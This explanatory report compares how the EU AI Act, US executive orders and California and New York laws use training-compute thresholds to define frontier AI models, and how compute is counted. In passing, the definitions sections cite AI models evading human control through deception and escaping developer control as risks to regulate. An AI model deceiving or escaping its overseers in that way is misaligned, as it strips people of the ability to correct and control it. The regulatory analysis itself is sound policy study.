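# EU and US Regulation of Frontier AI: Would Shared Compute Thresholds Help Regulators Cooperate?

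## How the EU and the United States came to regulate frontier AI by training compute

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. In 2023 the European Union and the United States both began to write rules for such models, and both chose to decide which models the rules would cover by the amount of computation used to train them. The EU's AI Act, a regulation that applies directly in every member state, has a threshold of 10^25 operations for its strictest duties. US Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed in October 2023, had a threshold of 10^26, ten times as high.

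President Donald Trump revoked that order in January 2025, and the United States has had no single definition since. California and New York have written the 10^26 figure into state law. Since June 2026, the federal government has relied on a classified test of what a model can do in cyber operations.

### Training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train a model. It is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each is a single calculation, such as a multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, liken training compute to the distance a car has travelled. It differs from a chip's speed, which is measured in operations per second and is like the speed of the car.

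Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100, a chip common in AI training, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at its rated speed of 312 trillion operations per second. At that speed, a developer would need about 53,000 of these chips for a week to reach the EU threshold, and ten times as many to reach the one in Biden's order. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computation costs about $7 million for a run of 10^25 operations and $70 million for one of 10^26, assuming cheap chip rental and excluding staff and earlier experiments.

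More computation tends to produce a more capable model. Training adjusts a model's parameters (the numerical values that determine its output) to reduce the errors in its predictions. Researchers have found that these errors decline in a regular way as developers increase model size, data and computation together. They call these regularities scaling laws. Models that predict better usually also do better on practical tasks such as programming or exam questions, but this link is looser. Some abilities appear in sudden jumps, and larger models have done worse on a few tasks.

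Training compute is less directly related to risk than to capability, because risk also depends on who uses a model and how well society can defend itself. Heim and Koessler therefore call training compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. Better algorithms weaken the link between compute and capability over time, because they let developers reach the same capability with less compute.

Lawmakers liked training compute as a measure in 2023 because they could apply it before a model existed, which is impossible with a capability test. A developer plans a large training run months ahead and can estimate the total from the model's design and the amount of data. After the run, it can calculate the actual figure, and the companies that rent out the chips can check it without seeing the design or the data. Because computation is expensive, a high threshold would also spare universities and small firms.

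OpenAI and Microsoft had each proposed something similar in May 2023, according to Pistillo and colleagues. The EU had also used a simple numerical filter before, in its Digital Services Act, which puts extra duties on online platforms with 45 million or more monthly users. Heim and Koessler recommend that regulators use compute similarly, as a first filter to pick out models for closer examination.

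A fixed compute threshold quickly becomes outdated, though, because training compute for notable models has grown about fourfold a year since 2010. At that rate, it takes roughly twenty months to grow tenfold, which is the gap between the European and American thresholds.

### The rules in order, 2023 to 2026

| Date | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Parliament's negotiating position, with duties for foundation models | |
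| 30 October 2023 | | Executive Order 14110, with a threshold of 10^26 operations |
| 9 December 2023 | Political agreement on the AI Act, with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP | |
| 13 June 2024 | Adoption of the AI Act | |
| 20 January 2025 | | Revocation of Executive Order 14110 |
| 2 August 2025 | Start of duties for providers of general-purpose models | |
| September 2025 | | California's S.B. 53 |
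| December 2025 | | New York's RAISE Act; executive order against state AI laws |
| By mid-2026 | | Approval of Illinois S.B. 315 |
| 2 June 2026 | | Executive Order 14409, with a classified cyber test |
| 2 August 2026 | Start of the Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models | |

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, when most AI systems did one job each, and it sorted them by use. The proposal would have placed heavy duties on systems for high-risk purposes but few on the companies that built the underlying models. ChatGPT did not fit this scheme when OpenAI released it in November 2022, because a single model could serve almost any purpose. The member states' governments, in the Council of the EU, adopted their position within days of the launch. The European Parliament did not adopt its position until June 2023, so it had time to respond, and it placed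 duties on "foundation models", the large models on which other companies build. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* recounts that compute entered the debate late, when negotiators for the Council and Parliament were already working towards a common text.

Those talks were in trouble by the autumn. Germany and France argued that the act should not regulate general-purpose models because rules would put their companies at a disadvantage, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Interpreting the EU's Political Agreement on the AI Act*. Agence Europe's *Despite progress on foundation models, negotiations between EU Council and European Parliament* reported that the negotiators met on 24 October and planned to meet again on 6 December.

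Biden signed his order between the two meetings. The order (Federal Register, 2023) relied on the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial supply for national defence. Companies developing "dual-use foundation models" had to tell the government about their training runs, who held the finished models and how those models were protected, and the results of safety tests. The Secretary of Commerce was to decide which models these duties covered, and the threshold of 10^26 operations applied only until she did.

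Two days later, Pouget (2023) argued in *Biden's AI Order Is Much-Needed Assurance for the EU* that the order could help the Europeans break their deadlock, because it showed that they would not be alone in restricting advanced AI and its definitions gave them "a useful reference point". He did not expect the EU to copy it. After the first day of the December talks, the negotiators had reportedly settled on a rule based on training compute (German Marshall Fund, *A Deal on the EU's AI Act*). They agreed on the remaining points in the early hours of 9 December (Data Protection Report, *The EU's AI Act*, 2023). They had discussed thresholds from 10^21 to 10^26 FLOP.

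The 10^25 threshold the EU chose was stricter than the American one, but some Europeans found it too lenient. The same day, the legal scholar Hacker (2023) objected that only GPT-4, potentially Gemini and perhaps one or two other models exceeded it.

A president can cancel a predecessor's executive order with a signature, and Trump ended the American half of this arrangement that way on his first day in office, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes.

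State legislatures kept the compute threshold in use. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's first attempt, S.B. 1047, in September 2024. A year later he signed a lighter law, S.B. 53, and New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Both laws combine the 10^26 threshold with a test of the developer's revenue, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Illinois has approved a similar bill that also requires developers to use outside evaluators.

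The Trump administration opposes such laws. Its December 2025 executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), set up a task force to challenge them in court, but an executive order cannot itself repeal a state law.

Events in 2026 led the federal government to resume some oversight of frontier AI. In April the AI company Anthropic restricted the release of its model Mythos, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities without human help. According to CSIS, the White House briefly considered a government review of such models before release, then settled for a voluntary scheme. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), allows a developer to give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted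 partners. Classified tests of cyber capability determine which models are covered. The order contains no compute threshold and states that it must not be read as authorising mandatory licensing.

Agencies had until 1 August 2026 to design the tests and the voluntary scheme. The next day, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, a year after those rules began to apply. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to the EU market and fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). Its evaluation unit had 36 staff at the time (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). The first formal requests for information went out to providers on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests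 for information*). By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, and officials in Brussels had begun to think about a global AI agreement after the US midterm elections (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

### How far each side influenced the other

According to CSIS, Biden's order was the first internationally influential document on frontier AI, and its compute threshold became a benchmark for the EU negotiators, who were turning to their own chapter on frontier models at about the same time. CSIS therefore doubts that the similar rules came from the "Brussels effect", a common explanation in which EU law spreads abroad because companies need the European market.

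From then until 2025 the frameworks evolved together, largely because the same people worked on them. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported S.B. 1047 in California and then chaired a working group on the EU's Code of Practice, which providers can voluntarily follow to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford was vice-chair of another of the code's working groups and co-wrote the report on frontier AI that Newsom commissioned after vetoing the bill. The same few companies also lobbied in each place.

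The dates fit this account, and so does Pouget's commentary from the week of the order. But the evidence is stronger for the choice of training compute as the measure than for the number, since the EU set its threshold at a tenth of the American one. The idea of using compute was also older than the order. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* traces it to the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research institute, and to a prominent paper of July 2023 that gave 10^26 FLOP as an example. Officials in Washington and Brussels may have read the same research, in which case the order's main contribution was to show that a large government would act on the idea.

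CSIS finds that by 2026 the European and American frameworks largely matched on what a developer should do: write and publish a safety framework, and assess and reduce the risks of its models. They still differed on which models and risks to include. CSIS warns that such differences in definition have delayed legislation before. Whether they also delay cooperation between authorities is a separate question.

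### The authorities

Several bodies would have to do the cooperating, and their powers differ widely:

- The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models under the AI Act.
- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tests frontier models by agreement with developers, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.
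- The National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence agency, has a director who decides which models are covered frontier models under the order of June 2026.
- The Bureau of Industry and Security, also in the Commerce Department, administers US controls on exports of sensitive technology.
- In the states, California's attorney general enforces S.B. 53 and the state's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports, while New York has given oversight to an office in its Department of Financial Services.

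### Three levels of interoperability

Interoperability is the degree to which two regulatory systems can use each other's information, findings or decisions without having identical rules. An American company that trains a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP must notify the Commission because the model exceeds the EU threshold. The same model falls below the threshold in California's S.B. 53, so the state may have no file on it.

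The EU and the United States could describe models in the same terms by writing one threshold into both laws. Alternatively, officials could draw up a crosswalk, a table that maps the terms and duties of one legal system onto those of the other. A common threshold of 10^25 operations would put a model in the same category in Brussels and in Sacramento, but it would not by itself give either authority any information from the other.

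Shared information means that authorities give each other documents, test results or incident reports. For instance, if CAISI had tested the model's ability to attack computer networks, it would send the results to the AI Office. Officials can in principle exchange papers about a named model however each of them classifies it, provided that the law and any confidentiality promises allow it.

The closest form of cooperation is to share decisions or recognise each other's. The AI Office might accept CAISI's evaluation in place of its own, or the two authorities might reach a finding together. When each side agrees in advance to accept the other's inspections or approvals, lawyers call it mutual recognition.

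A common compute threshold would give EU and US authorities shared terms, but people disagree about whether it would also help them exchange information about frontier models and enforce rules across the Atlantic. Supporters argue that authorities cooperate more easily when they are focused on the same models. Others agree that a common scope is needed but would base it on what models can do or which companies build them, because they consider compute too crude a measure. Sceptics of both approaches think legal powers matter more than definitions, because shared terms do little to help an authority that may not disclose a test result or has no power to act on one.

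## What the EU and US definitions cover

The EU and US compute thresholds differ in legal function as well as size. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is among the most capable, though the company behind it can dispute this. Executive Order 14110 used a threshold of 10^26 operations to determine who had to report to the government, but its definition of a dual-use foundation model did not specify an amount of compute.

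### General-purpose models under the AI Act

The AI Act has a broad lower tier of general-purpose AI models and a much smaller upper tier of models with systemic risk. Its duties fall on the provider, the company or other body that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. Article 3 of the act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can become part of many other systems. The definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release.

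A company cannot calculate "significant generality", so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Developers typically use about that much compute to train a model with one billion parameters on a large amount of data. The act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law, mention a billion parameters as a sign of generality.

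The criterion is only indicative. A model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, even if it took 10^24 FLOP to train. The Commission reaches the same conclusion about models that only play chess or forecast the weather. Conversely, a model below 10^23 FLOP can qualify if it is unusually versatile.

The guidelines do not bind companies, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the act with final authority. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them. They also appear to be current, since *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*, a survey of EU rules by the law firm DLA Piper, lists the Commission's guidelines up to July 2026 and shows no replacement.

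Providers in the lower tier must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Those that release a model under a free and open-source licence can be exempt from the documentation duty. This exemption does not apply in the upper tier, where providers must also evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack.

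### How a model enters the upper tier

A model belongs in the upper tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3 defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to such capabilities that can spread at scale through the products others build on the model. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, through the model's reach or through its effects on matters such as public health, security or fundamental rights.

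Under Article 51, the law presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider then follows the procedure in Article 52, which begins with a notice to the Commission within two weeks after the model reaches the threshold or the provider learns that it will.

The notice may be due before the model exists, because the Commission expects developers to estimate total compute before the main training run begins. If the estimate exceeds 10^25 FLOP, they must notify at once. Otherwise, they must keep tracking the total, including any compute they add after release. The notice gives the estimate to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and explains how the developer reached it.

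A provider can try to rebut the presumption in the same notice, but it bears the burden of proving that the model, exceptionally, does not present systemic risks. The Commission asks for benchmark results, or forecasts if training is still under way, and strongly advises providers to add details such as the model's architecture, size and training data. It then assesses whether this evidence clearly calls the presumption into question.

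The upper tier's duties continue to apply while the Commission considers the case. If the Commission intends to reject the arguments, it must first send the provider a draft decision and hear its reply. If it accepts them, the duties end, but the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

A provider cannot rebut the presumption and place its model in the lower tier by citing safeguards, such as the model's refusal of dangerous requests. In the Commission's view, the underlying risk remains and the provider must continue to manage it. A provider has a better argument if other models have overtaken its own, because the standard of "the most advanced models" rises as models improve. The Commission also considers how far a model exceeds 10^25 FLOP. A provider slightly above that threshold should therefore find the presumption easier to rebut as the largest training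 runs grow.

The Commission can also place a model below the threshold in the upper tier. It may designate one on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise it. Annex XIII of the act, which the website artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, contains the criteria. They include:

- the number of parameters, the size and quality of the data set, and the training compute, which the Commission may also infer from cost, time or energy use;
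- the kinds of input and output that the model can handle;
- results on benchmarks, the model's autonomy and the tools to which it has access;
- its reach in the EU market, which the act presumes to be high if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model;
- the number of registered end-users.

Some of these criteria are unrelated to the model's abilities, so a moderately capable model could qualify partly because thousands of European firms depend on it. The provider's additional duties begin when the Commission informs it of the decision, and the provider may ask for a reassessment after six months.

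A provider whose model is below 10^25 FLOP generally has no duty to notify the Commission, so designation depends on the Commission taking the initiative. Under the guidelines, only compute triggers the duty to notify (apart from a related rule on modified models), unless the Commission adds other benchmarks. A company with a small but very capable model might therefore be subject to the upper tier's duties without having had to notify the Commission.

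The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Commission's consolidated text of 27 July shows no changes to Articles 51 and 52, so the 10^25 threshold still applies. The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, which takes effect unless Parliament or the Council blocks it.

### Firms that modify someone else's model

Companies often take an existing model and train it further. The AI Act does not specify when such a company becomes the provider of a new model. As a rule of thumb, the Commission's guidelines treat it as one if its modification uses more than one-third of the compute used to train the original.

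The rule is relative because further training on the same data takes more compute when the model is larger, so the same modification could exceed a fixed threshold on a large model but not on a small one. If the firm does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the Commission substitutes one-third of the relevant threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for any other general-purpose model.

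The European Commission describes such cases as exceptional in its *General FAQ* and acknowledges in its guidelines that few modifications may currently reach the threshold. If a modification does reach it, the firm's documentation duties cover only the modification. If the original model has systemic risk, the firm must also notify the Commission and assess the risks itself, because the law presumes that the modified version has high-impact capabilities too.

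### The reporting number in Executive Order 14110

The 2023 order had a separate definition and reporting threshold. According to its text in the Federal Register, a dual-use foundation model was a model with broad training data, at least tens of billions of parameters and a wide range of uses. It also had to perform very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it would. The order gave three examples of such tasks:

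- making it much easier for non-experts to develop or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities automatically;
- evading human control through deception.

As in the EU, safeguards made no difference. A model met the definition even if its developer had tried to block the dangerous uses.

Another part of the order, section 4.2(b), made 10^26 operations the interim threshold for reporting, to apply until the Secretary of Commerce set her own conditions. The threshold was a thousand times lower, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA and protein sequences.

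On a plain reading, a company would have had to report on a model trained with more than 10^26 operations even if the model had no dangerous abilities, but not on a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations that met every part of the definition. The order also gave companies no procedure like the EU's for arguing that a model above the threshold was harmless.

The 2023 order's lower limit for biology has the same value as the Commission's criterion for a general-purpose model, but the two thresholds cover different models. If a laboratory had used 2 × 10^23 operations to train a model that can only design proteins, the order would have required the laboratory to report it. Under the AI Act, the model would probably not count as general-purpose, because it cannot generate language, images or video and performs a narrow set of tasks.

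Owners of large computing clusters also had to report, even if they did not train a model. The interim rule covered clusters in a single data centre, with fast connections between the machines, that could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. At full speed, such a cluster would need about eleven and a half days to reach 10^26 operations. The AI Act has no equivalent for cluster owners because its duties on general-purpose models apply to model providers.

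One part of the order did use compute as a proxy for capability. The president asked for regulations requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models that could be useful in cyberattacks. Until the Secretary defined those models, the order treated a model as one of them if its training needed more than 10^26 operations and took place on a cluster of the size just described. This is closer to the EU's presumption, except that the customer had no procedure for rebutting it.

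The order and Article 3 of the AI Act shared one definition word for word, that of a floating-point operation, which begins "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers". The order came first, so the EU's drafters may have copied it. But the order also counted integer operations (calculations with whole numbers), whereas the AI Act counts only floating-point operations.

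### Two tiers of developer in the state laws

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), or S.B. 53, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. Unlike the AI Act, it contains no rebuttable presumption, and a model below that threshold cannot qualify because of its capabilities.

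California divides the developers of these models by revenue. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained or begun to train a frontier model. According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, most duties apply only to large frontier developers, whose gross revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. This includes affiliates' revenue, so a small laboratory that belongs to a company with revenue above that amount counts as large.

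Under California's law, which has applied since January 2026, all frontier developers must publish basic information about a new model when they release it and report critical safety incidents to the state. Large developers must also publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

Legislators raised the limit in the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million to meet objections from the bill's opponents, according to an analysis by a committee of the California State Assembly. They also removed foundation models below the compute threshold from the bill, and removed the attorney general's power to adjust the bill's definitions by regulation. The state's Department of Technology reviews the definitions every year and can recommend changes, but only the legislature can make them.

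New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's S.B. 315 use the same two numbers, 10^26 operations and $500 million. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

### The classified cyber test in Executive Order 14409

The June 2026 order, published in the Federal Register, instructs several agencies to develop the classified test of "advanced cyber capabilities" and set the score at which a model becomes covered. Before deciding, the director of the National Security Agency must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which protects civilian government networks.

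Only the test result counts, so a small company's model could be covered, while the largest model in the world might not be if it were poor at hacking. The test is secret, so a developer cannot check for itself whether its model is covered, as it could with a compute threshold. The voluntary scheme lets it ask the government during development.

A covered model is eligible for this scheme, in which the government gets early access subject to rules on confidentiality and intellectual property. The government and the developer can also jointly choose trusted partners to receive the model before others do. Another part of the order asks officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain covered models, where appropriate, to defend their systems. The term therefore identifies models that could be useful for defence as well as dangerous if misused.

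Agencies may share assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order does not mention foreign governments. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, although it may have to leave out trade secrets. An American official could learn a model's European classification from that list without asking Brussels, but a European official has no comparable way to learn whether a model is covered in the United States.

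### Four invented models under each set of rules

Four hypothetical models, A to D, illustrate the differences. All four generate text and are available in the EU. The companies behind A, C and D each have annual revenue above $500 million.

- Model A took 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train.
- Model B took 2 × 10^26 FLOP, and its developer has revenue of $200 million.
- Model C took only 5 × 10^24 FLOP but is very good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities.
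- Model D is a modified model. One company trained the original with slightly more than 10^26 FLOP, and another then used 4 × 10^25 FLOP to modify it.

| Model | AI Act | Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | State laws | Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Presumption of systemic risk; notice due | No report due | Below the threshold | Depends on the cyber test |
| B | Presumption of systemic risk; notice due | Report due | Frontier model in California, but not a large developer in any of the three states | Depends on the cyber test |
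| C | General-purpose model; upper tier possible on capability or by designation | No report due, though the model may meet the definition | Below the threshold | Probably covered |
| D | Second company becomes a provider; presumption of systemic risk; notice due | Original reportable; no rule for the modified version | Above the threshold in California; status of the second company unclear | Depends on the cyber test |

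Model A falls between the two thresholds. Its provider has the full set of European duties unless it rebuts the presumption, but no American law with a compute threshold covers the model. Model B exceeds both thresholds, but its developer's revenue affects which duties apply in California. The AI Act has no revenue test for this tier, so B's developer has the same kinds of duty as a much richer one. In California, its revenue is too low for most of the duties to apply, though it would have counted as a large developer under the earlier limit of $100 million.

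Of the four models, Model C would most worry anyone concerned about cyberattacks, but it falls below every compute threshold for frontier models. EU rules can still cover it, but the Commission would first have to learn what the model can do. The 2026 US test is meant for this kind of model, but the government could expect early access only if the developer joined the voluntary scheme.

Model D's status depends on how each jurisdiction treats modified models. Under the Commission's guidelines, the second company becomes a provider with its own duties because it used 4 × 10^25 operations, more than one-third of the original model's 10^26 (about 3.3 × 10^25). Executive Order 14110 had no rule on modified models, so officials would have had to decide whether to count only the second company's operations, which fall below the order's threshold, or the total of about 1.4 × 10^26, which exceeds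 it.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that California's threshold counts compute from both the initial training and later modifications, which puts model D above the threshold. But the law regulates those who "trained or initiated the training" of a frontier model, and it is less clear whether that describes a company that built on another company's model.

The earlier Californian bill, S.B. 1047, would have counted a fine-tuned version of a covered model as a new covered model if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations, according to another committee analysis from the California State Assembly. Model D would have met that test, provided that the original had also cost more than $100 million to train, as the bill required. For an original trained with 10^26 FLOP, this fixed limit is close to the one set by the EU's one-third rule. For an original trained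 with 10^27 FLOP, the EU limit would be about eleven times higher than the bill's.

### What a common number would leave unchanged

A common threshold would resolve only one of these four cases. If the three states lowered their threshold to 10^25, model A would become a frontier model and its developer would have the duties of a large company. Model B's developer would still be too small for most duties, model C would still fall below the threshold, and the status of the company that modified model D would remain unclear. If the EU raised its threshold to 10^26 instead, model A would lose the presumption of systemic risk and the other three would keep their classifications. Neither change would affect the results of the federal test, which doesn't use compute.

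These models are hypothetical, so they do not show how common each case is. If many real models were trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, a shared threshold would matter more than one case in four suggests. The threshold would still have different legal effects. In Europe, a provider can contest its model's classification and the Commission can extend the upper tier to smaller models, whereas in California the threshold alone determines whether a model is covered.

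The thresholds could also diverge again after the authorities agreed on a number. The Commission can amend its threshold by delegated act, but California's legislature would have to pass a new law. No rule now obliges either to match the other's changes.

The laws also differ in the harms they cover. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) cites examples of systemic risk including help with chemical or biological weapons and loss of control over autonomous models, but also discrimination and disinformation on a large scale. The act sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage.

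California's law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. A model that systematically disadvantaged women in job applications across Europe could therefore present a systemic risk under EU law, but it would not meet California's definition of a catastrophic risk.

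Weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control appear in some form in the European examples, the 2023 order and the Californian law, so a crosswalk could start with them. But the details differ even in these areas. If a criminal directed a model to break into a hospital's computers, the 2023 order's example of automated cyberattacks would cover the attack, but California's cyberattack category would not, because a human was in charge.

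The 2026 order is narrower still, since its test measures only cyber capability. Even if the AI Office received a model's full test result, it would need other evidence on biological weapons, loss of control, discrimination and disinformation.

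## How training compute is counted, and whether two regulators would reach the same figure

Even if the EU and California adopted the same threshold, a model could be above it in one jurisdiction and below it in the other. This is because developers estimate training compute, and the result depends on their method and on which stages of development they include.

### Two ways to estimate the total

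Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues (2025) explain the two usual methods of counting training compute in *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*. They wrote it as outside experts for the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's science service, so their recommendations are not Commission policy.

The first method starts from the model's design:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

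A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the model first makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and the company trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

The second method starts from the hardware and requires no knowledge of the design:

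training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve. It is usually between 20 and 60 per cent for language models, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for earlier steps to finish. Meta used 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips. Multiplying round figures of 16,000 chips, a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second per chip, 40 per cent utilisation and 70 days (about 6.05 million seconds) again gives about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

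The 40 per cent utilisation and the 70 days are illustrative, so the close match does not confirm the total. The same calculation gives 2.9 × 10^25 at 30 per cent utilisation and 4.8 × 10^25 at 50 per cent.

Each method has its own sources of error. The formula based on parameters omits some operations whose number grows with the length of the training texts. For Llama, it gives a figure only about 6 per cent lower than the 4.06 × 10^25 operations from a detailed calculation, but the gap would be larger for a model trained mainly on very long texts. Some models also use only part of their parameters for each token, so entering the full number overestimates the total.

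The hardware method requires the chip's peak speed for the number format used in training. A chip typically performs twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, so using the speed for the wrong format can double or halve the result. The method also misses any work done on another company's chips, and it cannot separate two jobs that share the same chip.

Erben and colleagues compared both methods on 23 models whose developers had published enough information. The estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. In earlier research, where some of the inputs were guesses, they differed by a factor of at most about two. These differences are small compared with the tenfold gap between the EU and US thresholds, but a model near a threshold could still fall above it by one method and below it by the other.

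The study recommends that developers report both estimates and that regulators use an average. The main text proposes the geometric mean, but the annex with practical guidance proposes the harmonic mean, which is slightly lower. The difference can matter, because for estimates of 8.5 × 10^25 and 1.19 × 10^26, the geometric mean is just above 10^26 and the harmonic mean is just below it.

The European Commission did not adopt the proposal for two estimates. Its guidelines let providers choose any method, as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30 per cent and document their assumptions. If the EU threshold were 10^26, a provider could in good faith report 9 × 10^25 for a model that took 1.1 × 10^26. New York's law, as published by the New York State Senate, defines a frontier model without specifying a method or a margin of error. Legislators took that definition almost word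 for word from California's law, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

### Which operations count

Developers train most large models in several stages. In pre-training, a model learns to predict text from a very large data set. Developers then fine-tune it on smaller sets of examples, and may use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training favours the attempts that score well. They may also train it on synthetic data generated by other models or by earlier versions of the same model.

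The AI Act refers to the "cumulative" amount of computation, which, according to one of its recitals, includes pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The European Commission's guidelines add detailed rules. The state laws have a single sentence on the subject. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that California's total covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications".

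| Computation | EU (Commission guidelines) | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Counted | Counted |
| The developer's own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counted | Counted |
| Generating synthetic data | Counted, including discarded samples, unless the data are publicly accessible | Not mentioned |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments | Not counted | Not mentioned |
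| Training models that are later merged into one | Counted | Not mentioned |
| Training the larger model from which a smaller one is distilled | Not counted | Not mentioned |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | Not counted | Not mentioned |
| Integer operations | Not counted | Counted |

The EU column applies to the 10^25 threshold for systemic risk. For models in the lower tier, the guidelines count only computation that directly changes the parameters. Because the Commission uses two counting rules, a developer cannot simply compare one total with both thresholds.

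The laws treat fine-tuning and reinforcement learning the same way, but a regulator would still have to decide which computing belongs to these stages. During reinforcement learning, generating a model's attempts can take far more compute than training on them. Erben and colleagues estimate that AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to generate a move and about 10^11 to train on it. They would count both, because the moves depended on the program's ability at that moment and would have been much less useful for training another model. The state laws refer only to computing "for" reinforcement learning, which most naturally includes generating the attempts, but they do not specify this.

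Compute is harder to count when developers train on synthetic data. Suppose a developer has a model with 405 billion parameters generate 10 trillion tokens, and trains a new model of the same size on the best trillion. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so generating all 10 trillion takes 8.1 × 10^24 FLOP. Training on the selected trillion uses only 2.4 × 10^24. Under the EU guidelines, the developer would add both figures, because it needed all 10 trillion tokens to find the best ones. If it published the data, it could leave out the compute used to generate it, even though the new model would be the same.

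Erben and colleagues would exclude all compute used to generate reusable synthetic data. They compare this data to text by human authors, whose production nobody counts as training compute, and want companies that generate data themselves to be treated the same as companies that buy it. A buyer may also be unable to find out how much compute the seller used. They concede that the AI Act's recital includes synthetic data generation in the total. California's law is unclear on this point, and a developer there could reasonably argue that generating data is not part of a "training run".

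The largest differences arise when developers combine existing models. If a company trains ten models with 10^25 FLOP each and builds a single larger model from their parameters, the Commission's approach gives a total of 10^26, plus any further training. The JRC study would count only the component with the most compute, which gives 10^25. The two figures differ by a factor of ten, as do the European and American thresholds. The study argues that a combined model mostly reuses abilities its components already have, but it acknowledges that developers could exploit this rule to hide compute.

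In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the output of a larger "teacher". Harned's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* describes how a company might use distillation to stay below the EU threshold. The company trains a teacher with more than 10^25 FLOP, never offers it in Europe, and sells a student trained with less. The Commission's guidelines exclude the teacher's training compute from the student's total, so the student could stay under 10^25 even if it were nearly as capable as the teacher. The Commission could still designate the student as an upper-tier model.

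The first text of New York's law covered any model distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the distillation cost more than $5 million, according to a client alert on JD Supra, a legal publishing site. The legislature dropped this rule when it aligned the law with California's. The change made the two state laws easier to compare but removed a group of potentially capable models from New York's definition.

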